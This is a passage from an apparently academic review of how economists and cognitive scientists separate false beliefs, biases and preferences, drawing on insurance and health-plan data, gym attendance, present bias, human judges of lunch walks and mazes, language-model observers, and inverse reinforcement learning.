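Experimenters can also control beliefs about the odds by removing chance from the choice. Ryan Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, had people value sets of 100 boxes containing money. Suppose that ten boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty. The set can be offered as a lottery, which pays the contents of one box chosen at random, or as what Oprea calls a "mirror", which pays the average of all the boxes, $2.50 for certain. Paying $4 for the mirror is a dominated choice that neither a belief about luck nor a taste for risk can explain.

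Oprea found that people overvalued and undervalued mirrors in much the same pattern as lotteries, often just as strongly. People who did this more with mirrors also tended to do it more with lotteries. He concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when a valuation is complicated. If so, buyer B's overweighting may be an error that B would want help with, not a preference.

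Critics including Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu object that many of Oprea's participants answered questions about the instructions incorrectly. Someone who thinks that a mirror pays out one random box has a false belief about the task and will value the mirror like a lottery. Excluding everyone who made a mistake on the questions would deal with this, but could also exclude the people who find such valuations hardest, who are the people Oprea's explanation is about. A better test would have participants work out what several mirrors pay before they value any others, and then check whether the pattern remains.

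Enke, Graeber and colleagues take the more direct approach of asking people, in over 30 experiments from across economics, how unsure they are that their decision was the best one given their own preferences and information. A buyer who overweights a known 10% chance and is quite sure of the decision seems more likely to have an unusual preference than one who admits to guessing.

### What participants believe and what they report

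Noor and Yang's account of distrust implies that participants may not believe the odds an experimenter states. Letting them count the balls in an urn helps, and so does letting them learn from experience, but with experience the experimenter has to know what they observed. McGuire and Kable handled this by drawing one delay from each quarter of the range before repeating any quarter, so that even a few minutes of waiting gave a fair sample.

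Asking people for their beliefs has problems too. If researchers pay money for accuracy, cautious people may give answers near the middle to avoid a low payment. Many researchers, including Gonzalez-Fernandez, therefore pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. In a common version, someone who reports a probability r wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. A person whose real belief is p has the best overall chance of winning if they report r = p, whatever their attitude to risk.

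The incentive is weak, however, because reporting r instead of p lowers the chance of winning by only (r − p)². Someone who believes 70% and reports 60% lowers their chance of winning by one percentage point. People also find the formula confusing. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that explaining it in full pushed reports towards the middle of the scale, so Gonzalez-Fernandez told his participants only that honest answers would pay best. His software may still have influenced the answers, because it showed each person's first report as the starting point for the second. Anyone who didn't bother to move the sliders far would seem to give the earlier belief too much weight.

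Some people habitually exaggerate the probabilities they report, and others keep to the middle. A bicycle owner who puts the chance of theft at 13% may believe that, or may believe 10% and overstate small probabilities. Matching the theft to an urn, as in the insurance example, avoids this problem because the owner never has to state a probability. An owner who believes 10% but would report 13% should settle at 10 red balls.

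## Choices in insurance, health plans and other markets

Experimenters can show people the odds by letting them count the balls in an urn, but an insurance company records only what people bought and what they later claimed. Economists can use these records to estimate how likely a household is to make a claim, but the records don't show how likely the household thinks a claim is. Economists have therefore looked for menus of options and surveys that can make up for this missing information.

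### Car and home insurance

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 US households that first bought car and home insurance from the same company in 2005 or 2006. Each household had chosen three deductibles, the part of a loss the customer pays before the insurer pays the rest: one for collisions, one for other car losses, such as theft, and one for the home. The most common choice for each was $500. Barseghyan and colleagues predicted each household's chance of making a claim using over a million yearly records for car insurance and over a million for home insurance. The average predicted chance was 6.9% a year for collisions, 2.1% for other car losses and 8.4% for the home.

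Choices from a menu of three or more deductibles can show whether a buyer overweights a risk or dislikes it, which the single premium in the bicycle insurance example could not. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim would pay at most $50 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500, a change that saves it $25 on average. It may be acting as if the chance were 10% and not mind risk, or it may use the right chance and dislike risk strongly. In the first case, it will pay up to another $25 to go from $500 to $250, because half the reduction is worth half as much. In the second, it will pay only up to $18.61, because risk aversion matters less when the possible loss is smaller.

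The households' choices pointed mainly to inflated probabilities. The table gives the estimates for a typical household that could buy a policy with a $1,000 deductible for $200.

| Actual chance of a claim | Chance the household acts on | Average saving from a $500 deductible | Most the household would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | $10 | $57 |
| 5% | 11% | $25 | $75 |
| 10% | 16% | $50 | $104 |

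At a 5% chance, the household would pay $35 because of its estimated risk aversion alone and $56 because of the inflated probability alone. When Barseghyan and colleagues left inflated probabilities out of the model, they needed about twenty times as much risk aversion to fit the same choices.

They could also reject some other explanations, including one based on a theory by Kőszegi and Rabin. In that theory, people feel a claim as a loss compared with what they expected, and they dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. This has the same effect as inflating the probability of a claim, but it doesn't match the households' choices. If the effect were strong enough to make people act as if a 2% chance were 8%, it would make them act as if a 10% chance were about 38%, but the households acted as if it were 16%.

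As with the bicycle, each policy covers a single loss that either happens or doesn't, so the data cannot show whether the households overweighted the risks or had false beliefs about them. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the distinction doesn't matter for predicting simple choices like these but affects how strong the case is for teaching households about their risks.

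We can at least rule out one simple kind of false belief. A household that knew nothing about its own risk might guess the average, which for collisions is 6.9%. It would then overestimate a 2% chance and underestimate a 10% one. But the probabilities estimated from households' choices are too high in both cases.

Looking at how people choose pairs of deductibles, a test the same researchers proposed in another paper, could still separate the two accounts. Suppose two losses each have a 9% chance. With a weighting curve like the one estimated from the households, the larger loss gets a weight of 14.6% and the smaller one 4.3%. Raising either deductible above the other makes that loss the more heavily weighted one, which gives people who weight probabilities, but not people who misperceive the risks, a reason to choose the same deductible for both. When Barseghyan and colleagues simulated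 5,000 buyers of each kind, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 for those who weighted probabilities and 0.05 for those who misperceived them. The misperception model could not reproduce the high correlation even when the researchers refitted it to the choices of the buyers who weighted probabilities.

Real buyers may be harder to classify than simulated ones. Some people probably choose $500 for everything out of habit, which would look like probability weighting. The test also works only if people think about both policies together. In their study of the 4,170 households, Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that each household made its three choices separately, partly because psychologists have found that people often do this. If people do choose this way, pairs of deductibles can't distinguish the two accounts either.

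Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, describe a method that uses a person's choices among several plans to infer both their risk aversion and the risk they think they face. The method doesn't assume that people's beliefs are accurate, so an economist could compare the inferred risks with later claims to look for mistakes. But it can't distinguish overweighting a risk from having a false belief about it.

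### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

An economist can avoid the problem of unknown beliefs by finding a choice that no belief about the risk would justify. *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2015) examines such a choice at a large US firm that offered employees a new menu of health plans, many of them financially dominated. The published version, *Choose to Lose* (2017), covers 23,894 employees. Most of them chose a dominated plan, and their excess spending equaled 24% of the premiums for those plans.

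For example, suppose two health plans are identical except that one has a deductible of $500 instead of $1,000 and costs $600 more a year. An employee who chooses the lower deductible loses $600 if they never see a doctor, and still loses $100 if they have a $50,000 operation. Neither a belief about their health nor a dislike of risk can explain that choice.

A false belief about the plans could explain why an employee chooses the more expensive one with the lower deductible. The employee may think that the deductible applies to every hospital visit instead of once a year. With three visits, the lower deductible would then seem to save $1,500, well over the $600 it costs. Another employee may think that the cheaper plan excludes their doctor. Both are choosing sensibly, given what they think the plans offer. Someone with no false belief might also choose the lower deductible because they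 could not pay a $1,000 bill at short notice and would rather spread a larger sum over twelve monthly premiums. A comparison of yearly totals ignores when the money is due.

Bhargava and colleagues then ran experiments with hypothetical plans and much simpler menus. People made similar choices, so a long and confusing menu was probably not the main cause. The researchers blame poor knowledge of health insurance, together with naive ideas about health and price. For example, someone who knows what a deductible is might still choose badly by reasoning that sick people need low deductibles and never adding up the cost. Researchers could help separate the two causes by explaining the terms, checking that people understand them and offering the same plans again. Anyone who still chose the dominated plan would probably have understood it.

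Many other firms offer similar menus. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of firms that offer both, typically saving the employee over $500 a year. They suggest that employers may create these menus unintentionally. Sicker employees tend to choose low deductibles, which raises the average cost of those plans, and employers pass the difference on in premiums. An employee who assumes that the firm would not offer a plan that is worse for everyone has a reasonable but false belief.

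Other decisions by the same employees can help show how specific a mistake is. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses records from a large public university and a survey of its employees to study why those who choose a dominated health plan are also more likely to miss their employer's contribution to retirement savings. A false belief about one plan's deductible would not explain why someone leaves retirement money unclaimed, but a general lack of attention or financial knowledge might explain both mistakes.

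### Asking employees what they know

Economists who leave a false belief out of their model may mistake its effects for risk aversion. Suppose an employee pays $400 a year more for full cover than it saves them on average. An economist who assumes the employee is well informed will conclude that avoiding the risk is worth $400 to them. But the employee may wrongly think that only the expensive plan covers their doctor, and be willing to pay $300 for that. Avoiding the risk is then worth only $100 to them, and the usual estimate of risk aversion falls by about three quarters.

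Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, used a survey to make this kind of correction. They combined records of employees' plan choices and medical claims with survey answers about what the employees knew about their plans and how much hassle they expected the plans to involve. These answers helped predict which plan people chose, and including them in the model substantially lowered the estimated risk aversion.

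This matters when an employer wants to change the health plans it offers. In a 2013 working paper, Handel and Kolstad estimated how much a hypothetical new menu of plans would hurt employees by exposing them to more risk. The estimated loss was more than twice as large when their model did not account for what employees didn't know. An employer who relied on the larger figure might keep an expensive plan to protect employees from a risk that many of them don't much mind.

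A survey like this can't always show whether people's ignorance caused their choice or resulted from it, because someone who had already decided on full cover had little reason to read about the alternative. Giving a random group of employees the correct facts before they choose would test whether ignorance affects the choice.

### Why the timing of a task does not reveal impatience

People often pay their bills or file their taxes just before the deadline. Economists have taken this as a sign of *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens today. In the standard model, a person discounts costs and benefits by a long-run factor δ for each day of delay, and multiplies everything after today by a further factor β. Someone with β = 1 has no present bias, while someone with β = 0.5 gives everything after today half the weight it would otherwise have. A *sophisticated*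 person foresees that they will be just as biased tomorrow. A fully *naive* person is also biased today but falsely believes that they will have no present bias tomorrow.

People may put off a task because of present bias or because they hope for a more convenient day. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) proves that an observer who sees only when people complete a task can't tell these reasons apart.

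Suppose someone must pay a parking ticket within two days or owe a $10 late charge on the third. The effort of paying is low on 30% of days, moderate on 20% and high on 50%.

| | Trouble on an easy day | Trouble on a middling day | Trouble on a hard day | Cost of waiting, as felt on day one | Late charge, as felt on day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | $2 | $8 | $12 | $7.20 | $10 |
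| Present bias (β = 0.5) | $1 | $4 | $12 | $3.05 | $5 |

On day two, each person pays if the trouble of paying feels smaller than the late charge. On day one, they compare the trouble with the expected cost of waiting. For the person without the bias, this cost is 0.3 × $2 + 0.2 × $8 + 0.5 × $10 = $7.20. For the person with the bias, it is 0.5 × (0.3 × $1 + 0.2 × $4 + 0.5 × $10) = $3.05. Both pay on day one only if the day is easy, and on day two if it is easy or middling. An observer would therefore see that either person has a 30% chance of paying on day one and, if they waited, a 50% chance of paying on day two.

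Whether the person with present bias foresees it also makes no difference here. A naive person, who doesn't foresee it, expects to pay tomorrow if the trouble is below $10, but will pay only if it is below $5. Since the trouble is never between $5 and $10, this false belief doesn't change what they do.

Heidhues and Strack show that this is not a trick of the numbers. Take any list of daily completion probabilities between 0 and 1 that never falls as the deadline approaches. For any β and δ in the usual range, and any known penalty, there is a distribution of costs and benefits that would make a person with those preferences act in exactly that way. This holds for sophisticated people and for fully naive ones, though Heidhues and Strack don't prove it for people who foresee only part of their bias. The argument runs as follows:

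1. A person does the task when today's payoff is better than the value of waiting. With fewer days left, there are fewer chances of a good one, so the value of waiting never rises. The chance of completing the task therefore never falls as the deadline approaches, with or without present bias.
2. Suppose that people complete the task 30% of the time on one day and 50% on the next. The observer can match this by assuming that 20% of days have payoffs good enough for the second day but not for the first.
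3. This assumption affects the value of waiting on earlier days, so the observer has to find a distribution that fits every day at once. For sophisticated people, the problem reduces to a set of linear equations with a solution. For naive people, a fixed-point theorem guarantees one.

Heidhues and Strack simplify the observer's task by letting the observer know the exact probabilities and assume that payoffs follow the same distribution every day. If the distribution could change from day to day, the observer could explain any pattern.

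Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of payoffs, and that assumption then determines the answer. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a person without present bias has five days to do a task. An economist who knows the mean and variance of the payoffs estimates β, which measures present bias, using four standard distributions that all have the wrong shape. The estimates range from 0.56 to 0.82, although the true value is 1, meaning no present bias.

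An economist could learn more by also finding out, each day, how much the person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. If the person is waiting for a better day, that option should lose value quickly as the days run out. But in the same example, when the economist already knows δ, five days of these data fit any β from 0.82 to 1.28, while twenty days would give a precise estimate.

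### Paying for gym visits that never happen

Heidhues and Strack note that contracts can reveal more than deadlines do, because a contract's value may depend on what the buyer does later. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who paid over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them more than $17, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100. Over a whole membership, they paid on average about $600 more than they would have with passes.

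At $10 a visit, a $70 monthly membership costs as much as seven visits, so it makes sense for anyone who expects to go more often than that. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym users in a shopping mall how often they expected to go the following month, the average answer was 9.5. The average in the club records was 4.17. The people surveyed were not the members in those records, but attendance was similarly low for men and women of all ages at all three clubs. When asked to imagine that they expected to go only five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred a ten-visit pass to the membership.

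A sophisticated person might buy a gym membership they expect to underuse, because once they have paid, each visit is free and they are more likely to go. This could explain the high price per visit, but not why people overestimate how often they will go or why members were slow to cancel. On average, more than two full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the membership, and the member paid $187 in fees for that time.

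To judge whether this delay was reasonable, DellaVigna and Malmendier assumed that on at least one day in five, cancelling costs the member no more than $10 in time and effort. A member who will never go again saves $2.33 a day by cancelling, so should cancel in less than five days on average. For a delay of 70 days to be reasonable, cancelling would have to cost at least $163 more on most days than on the easiest day, which is hard to believe when cancelling means sending a letter. Heidhues and Strack's theorem implies that the timing is evidence only because we have some idea of these costs.

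DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation, but they describe two versions of it. Members may have a present bias that they don't foresee, or they may have no such bias and expect to be less busy next month than they will be. Both versions involve a false belief about oneself, and both fit all the main findings. A reward for each visit might help members with an unforeseen bias, whereas members who misjudge how busy they will be mostly need to see their own attendance records before they sign. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings, though not the 9.5 visits that people in the mall expected.

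### Measuring expectations

If economists asked people to state their expectations as probabilities, as Manski advised, they could test the assumption that people know the true odds, or do without it. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim acts as if the chance were 11%. If it says the chance is 11%, it has a false belief. If it says 5%, it knows the odds but overweights them. If it says 8%, it overestimates the chance and also overweights it.

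Many economists have distrusted survey questions about probabilities because respondents, unlike buyers, have no money at stake. People also round their answers, often to the nearest 5 or 10, and some say "50%" when they have no idea. Rounding is a particular problem with insurance, where the probabilities are small. A household that rounds to the nearest 5 will say "10%" whether it believes 8% or 12%, so rounding can hide most of the difference economists are looking for.

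Another objection is that people may not act on the probability they report. Somebody who has never thought about the chance of a burst pipe can give a figure when asked, but may have chosen their deductible because a friend had the same one. Manski's proposal is most useful where economists can check the answers against other data, as DellaVigna and Malmendier did with attendance records.

Despite these objections, asking for probabilities has become routine. Since 2013, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run a monthly survey that asks about 1,300 people for the chance that they will lose their job in the next year, among other things. For inflation, respondents divide 100% between several ranges, which shows how sure they are as well as what they expect. Gonzalez-Fernandez's 2026 experiment with urns did much the same with sliders. An insurance survey would need to ask people when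 they choose a policy, because making a claim later may change what a household believes.

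## How human observers explain other people's mistakes

Most of us have an opinion about why someone pays for a gym they never visit, even without survey answers. We might think the member keeps giving in to the temptation to stay home, or that they misjudged how busy the autumn would be. The behaviour fits both explanations, so an observer who prefers one must be adding assumptions. Researchers can identify those assumptions by showing many people the same behaviour and asking them to explain it.

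### A walk to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses short walks on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into that shop instead. Her walk makes little sense whatever she prefers, because the other doughnut shop is nearer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route, past the noodle shop, and eats at the café.

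Both walks make sense for someone who discounts hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Evans and colleagues also let each restaurant give one reward on arrival and another a step later, since tempting food is often nicer at first than afterwards. Suppose that k = 1, that doughnuts give 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, and that the café gives nothing on arrival and 10 a step later. If we ignore the effort of walking, the possible lunches look like this from the starting point:

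| Lunch | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 2 | 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 |
| Doughnut shop on the way to the café | 3 | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50 |
| Café by the short route | 5 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| Café by the long route | 8 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

The café by the short route looks best at first. But at the door of the doughnut shop, doughnuts are worth 10 − 10/2 = 5, while the café, two steps further on, is worth 10/4 = 2.5. Alice is naive about this change, so she sets off for the café by the short route and ends up with doughnuts. Beth is sophisticated, so she compares only the lunches she would actually eat and chooses the long route.

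Alice therefore has a cognitive bias and also a false belief, which is about herself. Beth has the same bias without the false belief.

### Inferring everything at once

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that watches a walk and infers what kind of agent took it. It describes an agent by five things:

θ = (p, U, Y, k, α)

Here p is the agent's prior about the world, such as which restaurants are open, and U is the utility of each restaurant. Y is the agent's type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting), k is the discount rate, and α controls noise. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of α times the action's expected utility, so an agent with α = 0 chooses at random and one with a very large α almost always chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

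The program then applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the observer's prior. Evans and colleagues made every value of each item equally likely within a fixed range and had the program check a grid of possible combinations. The result is a joint posterior, which shows which beliefs go with which desires and biases.

If Alice knows all about the restaurants, the program infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than doughnuts, but not enough to walk past the doughnut shop. With the numbers above, the café's later reward has to be between about 5.8 and 20. If it were lower, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were higher, she would have resisted the doughnuts.

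If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not have known, another possible explanation for her walk is that she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and went on to the café. In the joint posterior, if Beth was confident that the shop was open, she probably likes noodles very much. If she thought it was closed, her walk is no evidence of whether she likes them. A single detour therefore fits both a bias that Beth manages well and a false belief about opening hours. Watching her the next day would help, because if she had only wanted noodles, she would now know that the shop was closed and have no reason to go that way.

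### What the judges said

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people explain these walks as the program does. In the first, they told 120 people that the walker had accurate knowledge and showed them two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. One group then saw Alice's walk and another saw Beth's. Participants scored four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. They found it less plausible that the walker wanted variety, liked long walks or preferred doughnuts. Because the instructions ruled out false beliefs, this experiment shows only that people readily think of temptation.

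The second experiment allowed false beliefs and left out the earlier walks. Thirty-one judges explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. This time, explanations based on false beliefs and on ordinary preferences did better than those based on temptation. Some judges thought the walker had headed for the noodle shop and found it closed. Others thought the walker did not know about the nearer doughnut shop, or liked the further one better. The program's three leading explanations for each walk matched the judges'.

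In the program, temptation is the weaker explanation because it accounts for Beth's detour only under a narrow range of utilities. If 10% of the possible utilities would lead a sophisticated agent to take the detour, and 40% would lead someone who expects the noodle shop to be open to take it, the detour supports the false belief four times as strongly. The judges may have reasoned this way, or they may simply think that people are misinformed about opening hours more often than they plan around the temptation of doughnuts.

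The judges' explanations seem to have depended heavily on what they knew about the walker. They explained nearly the same walks by temptation in one experiment and mostly by other causes in the next. But Evans and colleagues also changed the earlier walks and the way the judges gave their answers, so the information about the walker's knowledge may not account for the whole difference.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone go to lunch three times. The person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the same detour as Beth, and 54% of the participants judged that this person preferred the café. The program gave that preference a probability of 0.59, and a higher one when its starting assumptions made noisy behaviour less likely. A version without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

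This is weak evidence for the agreement Evans and colleagues see between people and program. They report a margin of 7 percentage points either way. If each judge gave one answer, that is one standard error, and the usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from 40% to 68%, so the judges could easily have been evenly split. The two numbers also measure different things, since 0.59 is how confident one observer should be and 54% is the share of observers who gave a particular answer, however sure they were. The result does count against the idea that people just pick whatever someone chooses most often, because then hardly anyone would have said the café.

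### Beliefs and desires together

A false belief often explains an action only when combined with a particular desire. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people infer the two together. In one animation, a hungry student can see a Korean food truck from his office. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although the scene didn't contain one.

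Sixteen people from an MIT volunteer pool rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in scenes like this one. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings in 73 scenes with the predictions of four models. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| How the model assumes people judge | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| They infer beliefs and desires together, and expect efficient walking | 0.91 | 0.78 |
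| They assume that the student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| They ignore the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| They look only at which way the student moves | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that ignores false beliefs also does worse on desires, because it leaves out the possibility that the student is walking towards a truck that isn't there. The belief ratings alone do not prove that people reason about minds, because a simple rule about movement fits them almost as well. That rule did much worse in a second experiment, in which 176 US residents had to work out where three food carts were.

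The judges in this second experiment knew that the walker preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. Suppose he looks at the north spot, then the west spot, and returns north to eat. The north cart cannot be the Afghan one, or he would have stopped there the first time. It cannot be the Colombian one, because he would have checked the east before settling for it. So it is the Burmese cart, and he must have found the Afghan one closed in the west. Most judges reached this answer. The judges' average ratings over all the scenes correlated at 0.91 with the full model and 0.61 with the movement rule.

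These judges assumed that the walker was rational, which is usually a good assumption about someone walking to lunch. But the experiments show little about when people would see a bias instead. In the model, a walker can have false beliefs and make random errors, but has no systematic bias. Baker and colleagues also made five scenes that no rational walker would produce. These may have been the most useful scenes for our question, but they were left out of the analysis. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect too much rationality in other areas, which would explain why demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising.

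### Mistakes in planning

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) looks at people who know the facts but don't think far enough ahead. We might call it a slip if someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, but if they reach the bus stop first, they probably forgot to plan for the keys.

In one experiment, a player in a maze wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The player heads for the red gem and uses a key on the first of two doors without collecting the keys needed for the rest of the way, which puts the gem permanently out of reach. As soon as the first door opened, the 18 judges recognised that the player wanted the red gem. A standard model, in which the player plans perfectly apart from random errors, instead lowered the probability that the player wanted the red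 gem and raised the probability for a yellow one, because the player could still reach the yellow gem without a key.

Alanqary and colleagues did better with a model of a player who plans a few steps ahead, acts and then plans again. Its predictions correlated with the judges' average answers at 0.87. In another experiment, 27 judges watched someone build words out of lettered blocks. When the builder spelled "paer", the judges inferred that the word was meant to be "pear", while the standard model rated "reap" more likely because it takes fewer moves to spell from "paer". Predictions from a model that allowed for confused goals, short-sighted plans and slips correlated with the judges' answers at 0.86.

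Alanqary and colleagues assume that the player and the observer both understand the maze correctly, so their maze does not show whether people can tell poor planning from a false belief. A player who thought they could reuse keys would have taken the same path, and would have been planning well. The second door could distinguish the two cases, because this player would try the old key there and a player who had failed to plan would not.

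People can also recognise what someone wants without knowing why they failed to get it. When Alanqary and colleagues asked whether a mistake had occurred, judges never reported one that wasn't there, but they noticed real ones only 81% of the time in the maze and 70% with the blocks. Judges correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

### What makes an explanation attractive

When people explain an action by a belief, they have many beliefs to choose from. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) compared possible reasons for their choice, including how accurate and how informative a statement about the person's beliefs would be. It reports that the best single predictor was causal relevance, or whether the belief helped to cause the action. This habit is sensible, but an observer who finds a belief that would explain a mistake might then stop looking for a bias, a possibility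 the experiment did not test.

Observers also use what they know about the social situation. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants judged how much a person wanted a food from whether the person ate it, how much effort that took and whether the person had to share it. Sharing was stronger evidence of desire when the two people had a more formal relationship. For example, someone who asks to try their boss's noodles probably wants them more than someone who asks to try a close friend's, because asking a boss is more awkward. An observer who mistook the boss for a friend would underestimate how much the person wanted the noodles.

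### Language models as observers

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave Baker and colleagues' food-truck scenes to three AI models that could process text and pictures. They compared the models' answers with the average human answers from the original study.

| Observer | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 0.01 |
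| o3 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with a separate inference program | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In the last row, Gemini only translated the scene into a formal description, and a program like Baker and colleagues' model did the reasoning. When Gemini had the formal description but did the reasoning itself, it scored 0.19 and 0.03, so misreading the pictures was not its only problem. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all three models, and these scores don't measure what their successors can do.

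*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested the later GPT-5 on a different skill, outguessing an opponent in repeated games. GPT-5 adjusted to how deeply its opponent was reasoning and did better than human players at a version of rock-paper-scissors. But a player can predict an opponent's next move without deciding whether the opponent is misinformed or biased.

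Agreement between people and language models is poor evidence that either has explained a mistake correctly, because both could make the same error. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large collection of real human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. Human observers also expect others to choose rationally.

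### Agreement and accuracy

The high correlations in these studies are mostly with averages, which hide disagreement between individuals. Ying and colleagues asked about 20 people to judge each of five versions of the key-and-door maze. When they split the judges in half, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.73 to 0.80. If each half had about ten judges, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that two individual judges would correlate at only 0.2 to 0.3. Some of that disagreement will be carelessness, but some of it may come from different assumptions about how people behave. In Evans and colleagues' third experiment, all the judges saw the same three lunches, and 46% of them chose doughnuts.

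The judges also came from a narrow range of cultures. Baker and colleagues' judges came from MIT's volunteer pool and the general US population, and all of Alanqary and colleagues' judges were from the US. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Americans and Indians explaining the same behaviour in systematically different ways, which is a reason to expect less agreement in a wider sample.

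Even if all observers agreed, that would show only that they share assumptions. Whether those assumptions are right is partly a normative question. Alice and Beth are invented, so there is no fact about what they wanted against which to check the judges' answers. Alanqary and colleagues paid judges for identifying the true goal, but they had chosen that goal themselves and designed the mistakes to be recognisable. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for testing programs like theirs.

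A stricter test would use real people whose beliefs an experimenter had already changed. In Kidd and colleagues' marshmallow experiment, the researchers knew which children had met an adult who broke her promises. They could show observers only the marshmallow test and ask why each child who ate early did. If the observers blamed weak self-control as often for the children who had been let down as for the others, they might be missing the main cause even if they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

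## Algorithms that learn beliefs or biases from behaviour

A program that explains people's mistakes needs assumptions, as a human judge does, but its designers have to write them down. Many of these programs use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and learns a policy that earns a lot of reward.

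To do this, the program also needs a planner, which its designers usually choose in advance. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes three common choices. The simplest is that the person always acts optimally. The second is Boltzmann rationality, the noisy rule that Evans and colleagues used, in which people take better actions more often. The third, causal entropy maximisation, is related to the Boltzmann rule, but the person values some randomness in their own actions as well as the reward. Programs that use any of these planners normally assume that the person knows what their actions will do.

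Other programs drop some of these assumptions. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, let people be wrong about what their actions do, but assume they choose almost optimally given their beliefs. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, make a similar assumption and also infer the reward function. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, try to learn the whole planner.

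| Method | What the designers assume or supply | What the program infers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | True beliefs and a decision rule | Reward function |
| Reddy and colleagues | Reward functions for practice tasks, near-optimal choice given beliefs | Beliefs about what actions do |
| Kwon and colleagues | Optimal choice given beliefs, a short list of adjustable quantities | Beliefs and reward function |
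| Shah and colleagues, first method | Reward functions for some tasks, the same planner in every task | Planner, then the other reward functions |
| Shah and colleagues, second method | A planner close to optimal, the same in every task | Planner and reward functions |

### What a player thinks the buttons do

Suppose someone playing a computer game keeps crashing a spaceship. If we know they want to land it, we can ask what they would have to believe about the controls for their button presses to make sense. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, remarked that researchers had paid little attention to this problem. Reddy and colleagues approach it as follows:

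1. Collect a person's actions on several tasks with known goals.
2. Let Q(s, a) be how good action a seems to the person in situation s. This is the reward they expect at once plus the value of the situation they expect to reach, so it depends on what they think the action does.
3. Assume that they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a).
4. Adjust the person's supposed beliefs until the actions they took become as probable as possible.

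With only one task, the program can explain almost any behaviour by modelling the person as believing that every button leads straight to the target. That explanation fails when the same person has to reach several targets, because one button can't lead straight to all of them.

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users. One user steered an object that kept drifting after each push, but believed it would stop when the pushing stopped. The method recovered this belief. In another test, a user on a 7 × 7 grid had mixed up the four direction buttons. A standard program that assumed the user understood the buttons could not learn the right rewards from the user's misguided moves. It could once it used the beliefs the new method had inferred. A program that tried to learn the beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than the new method.

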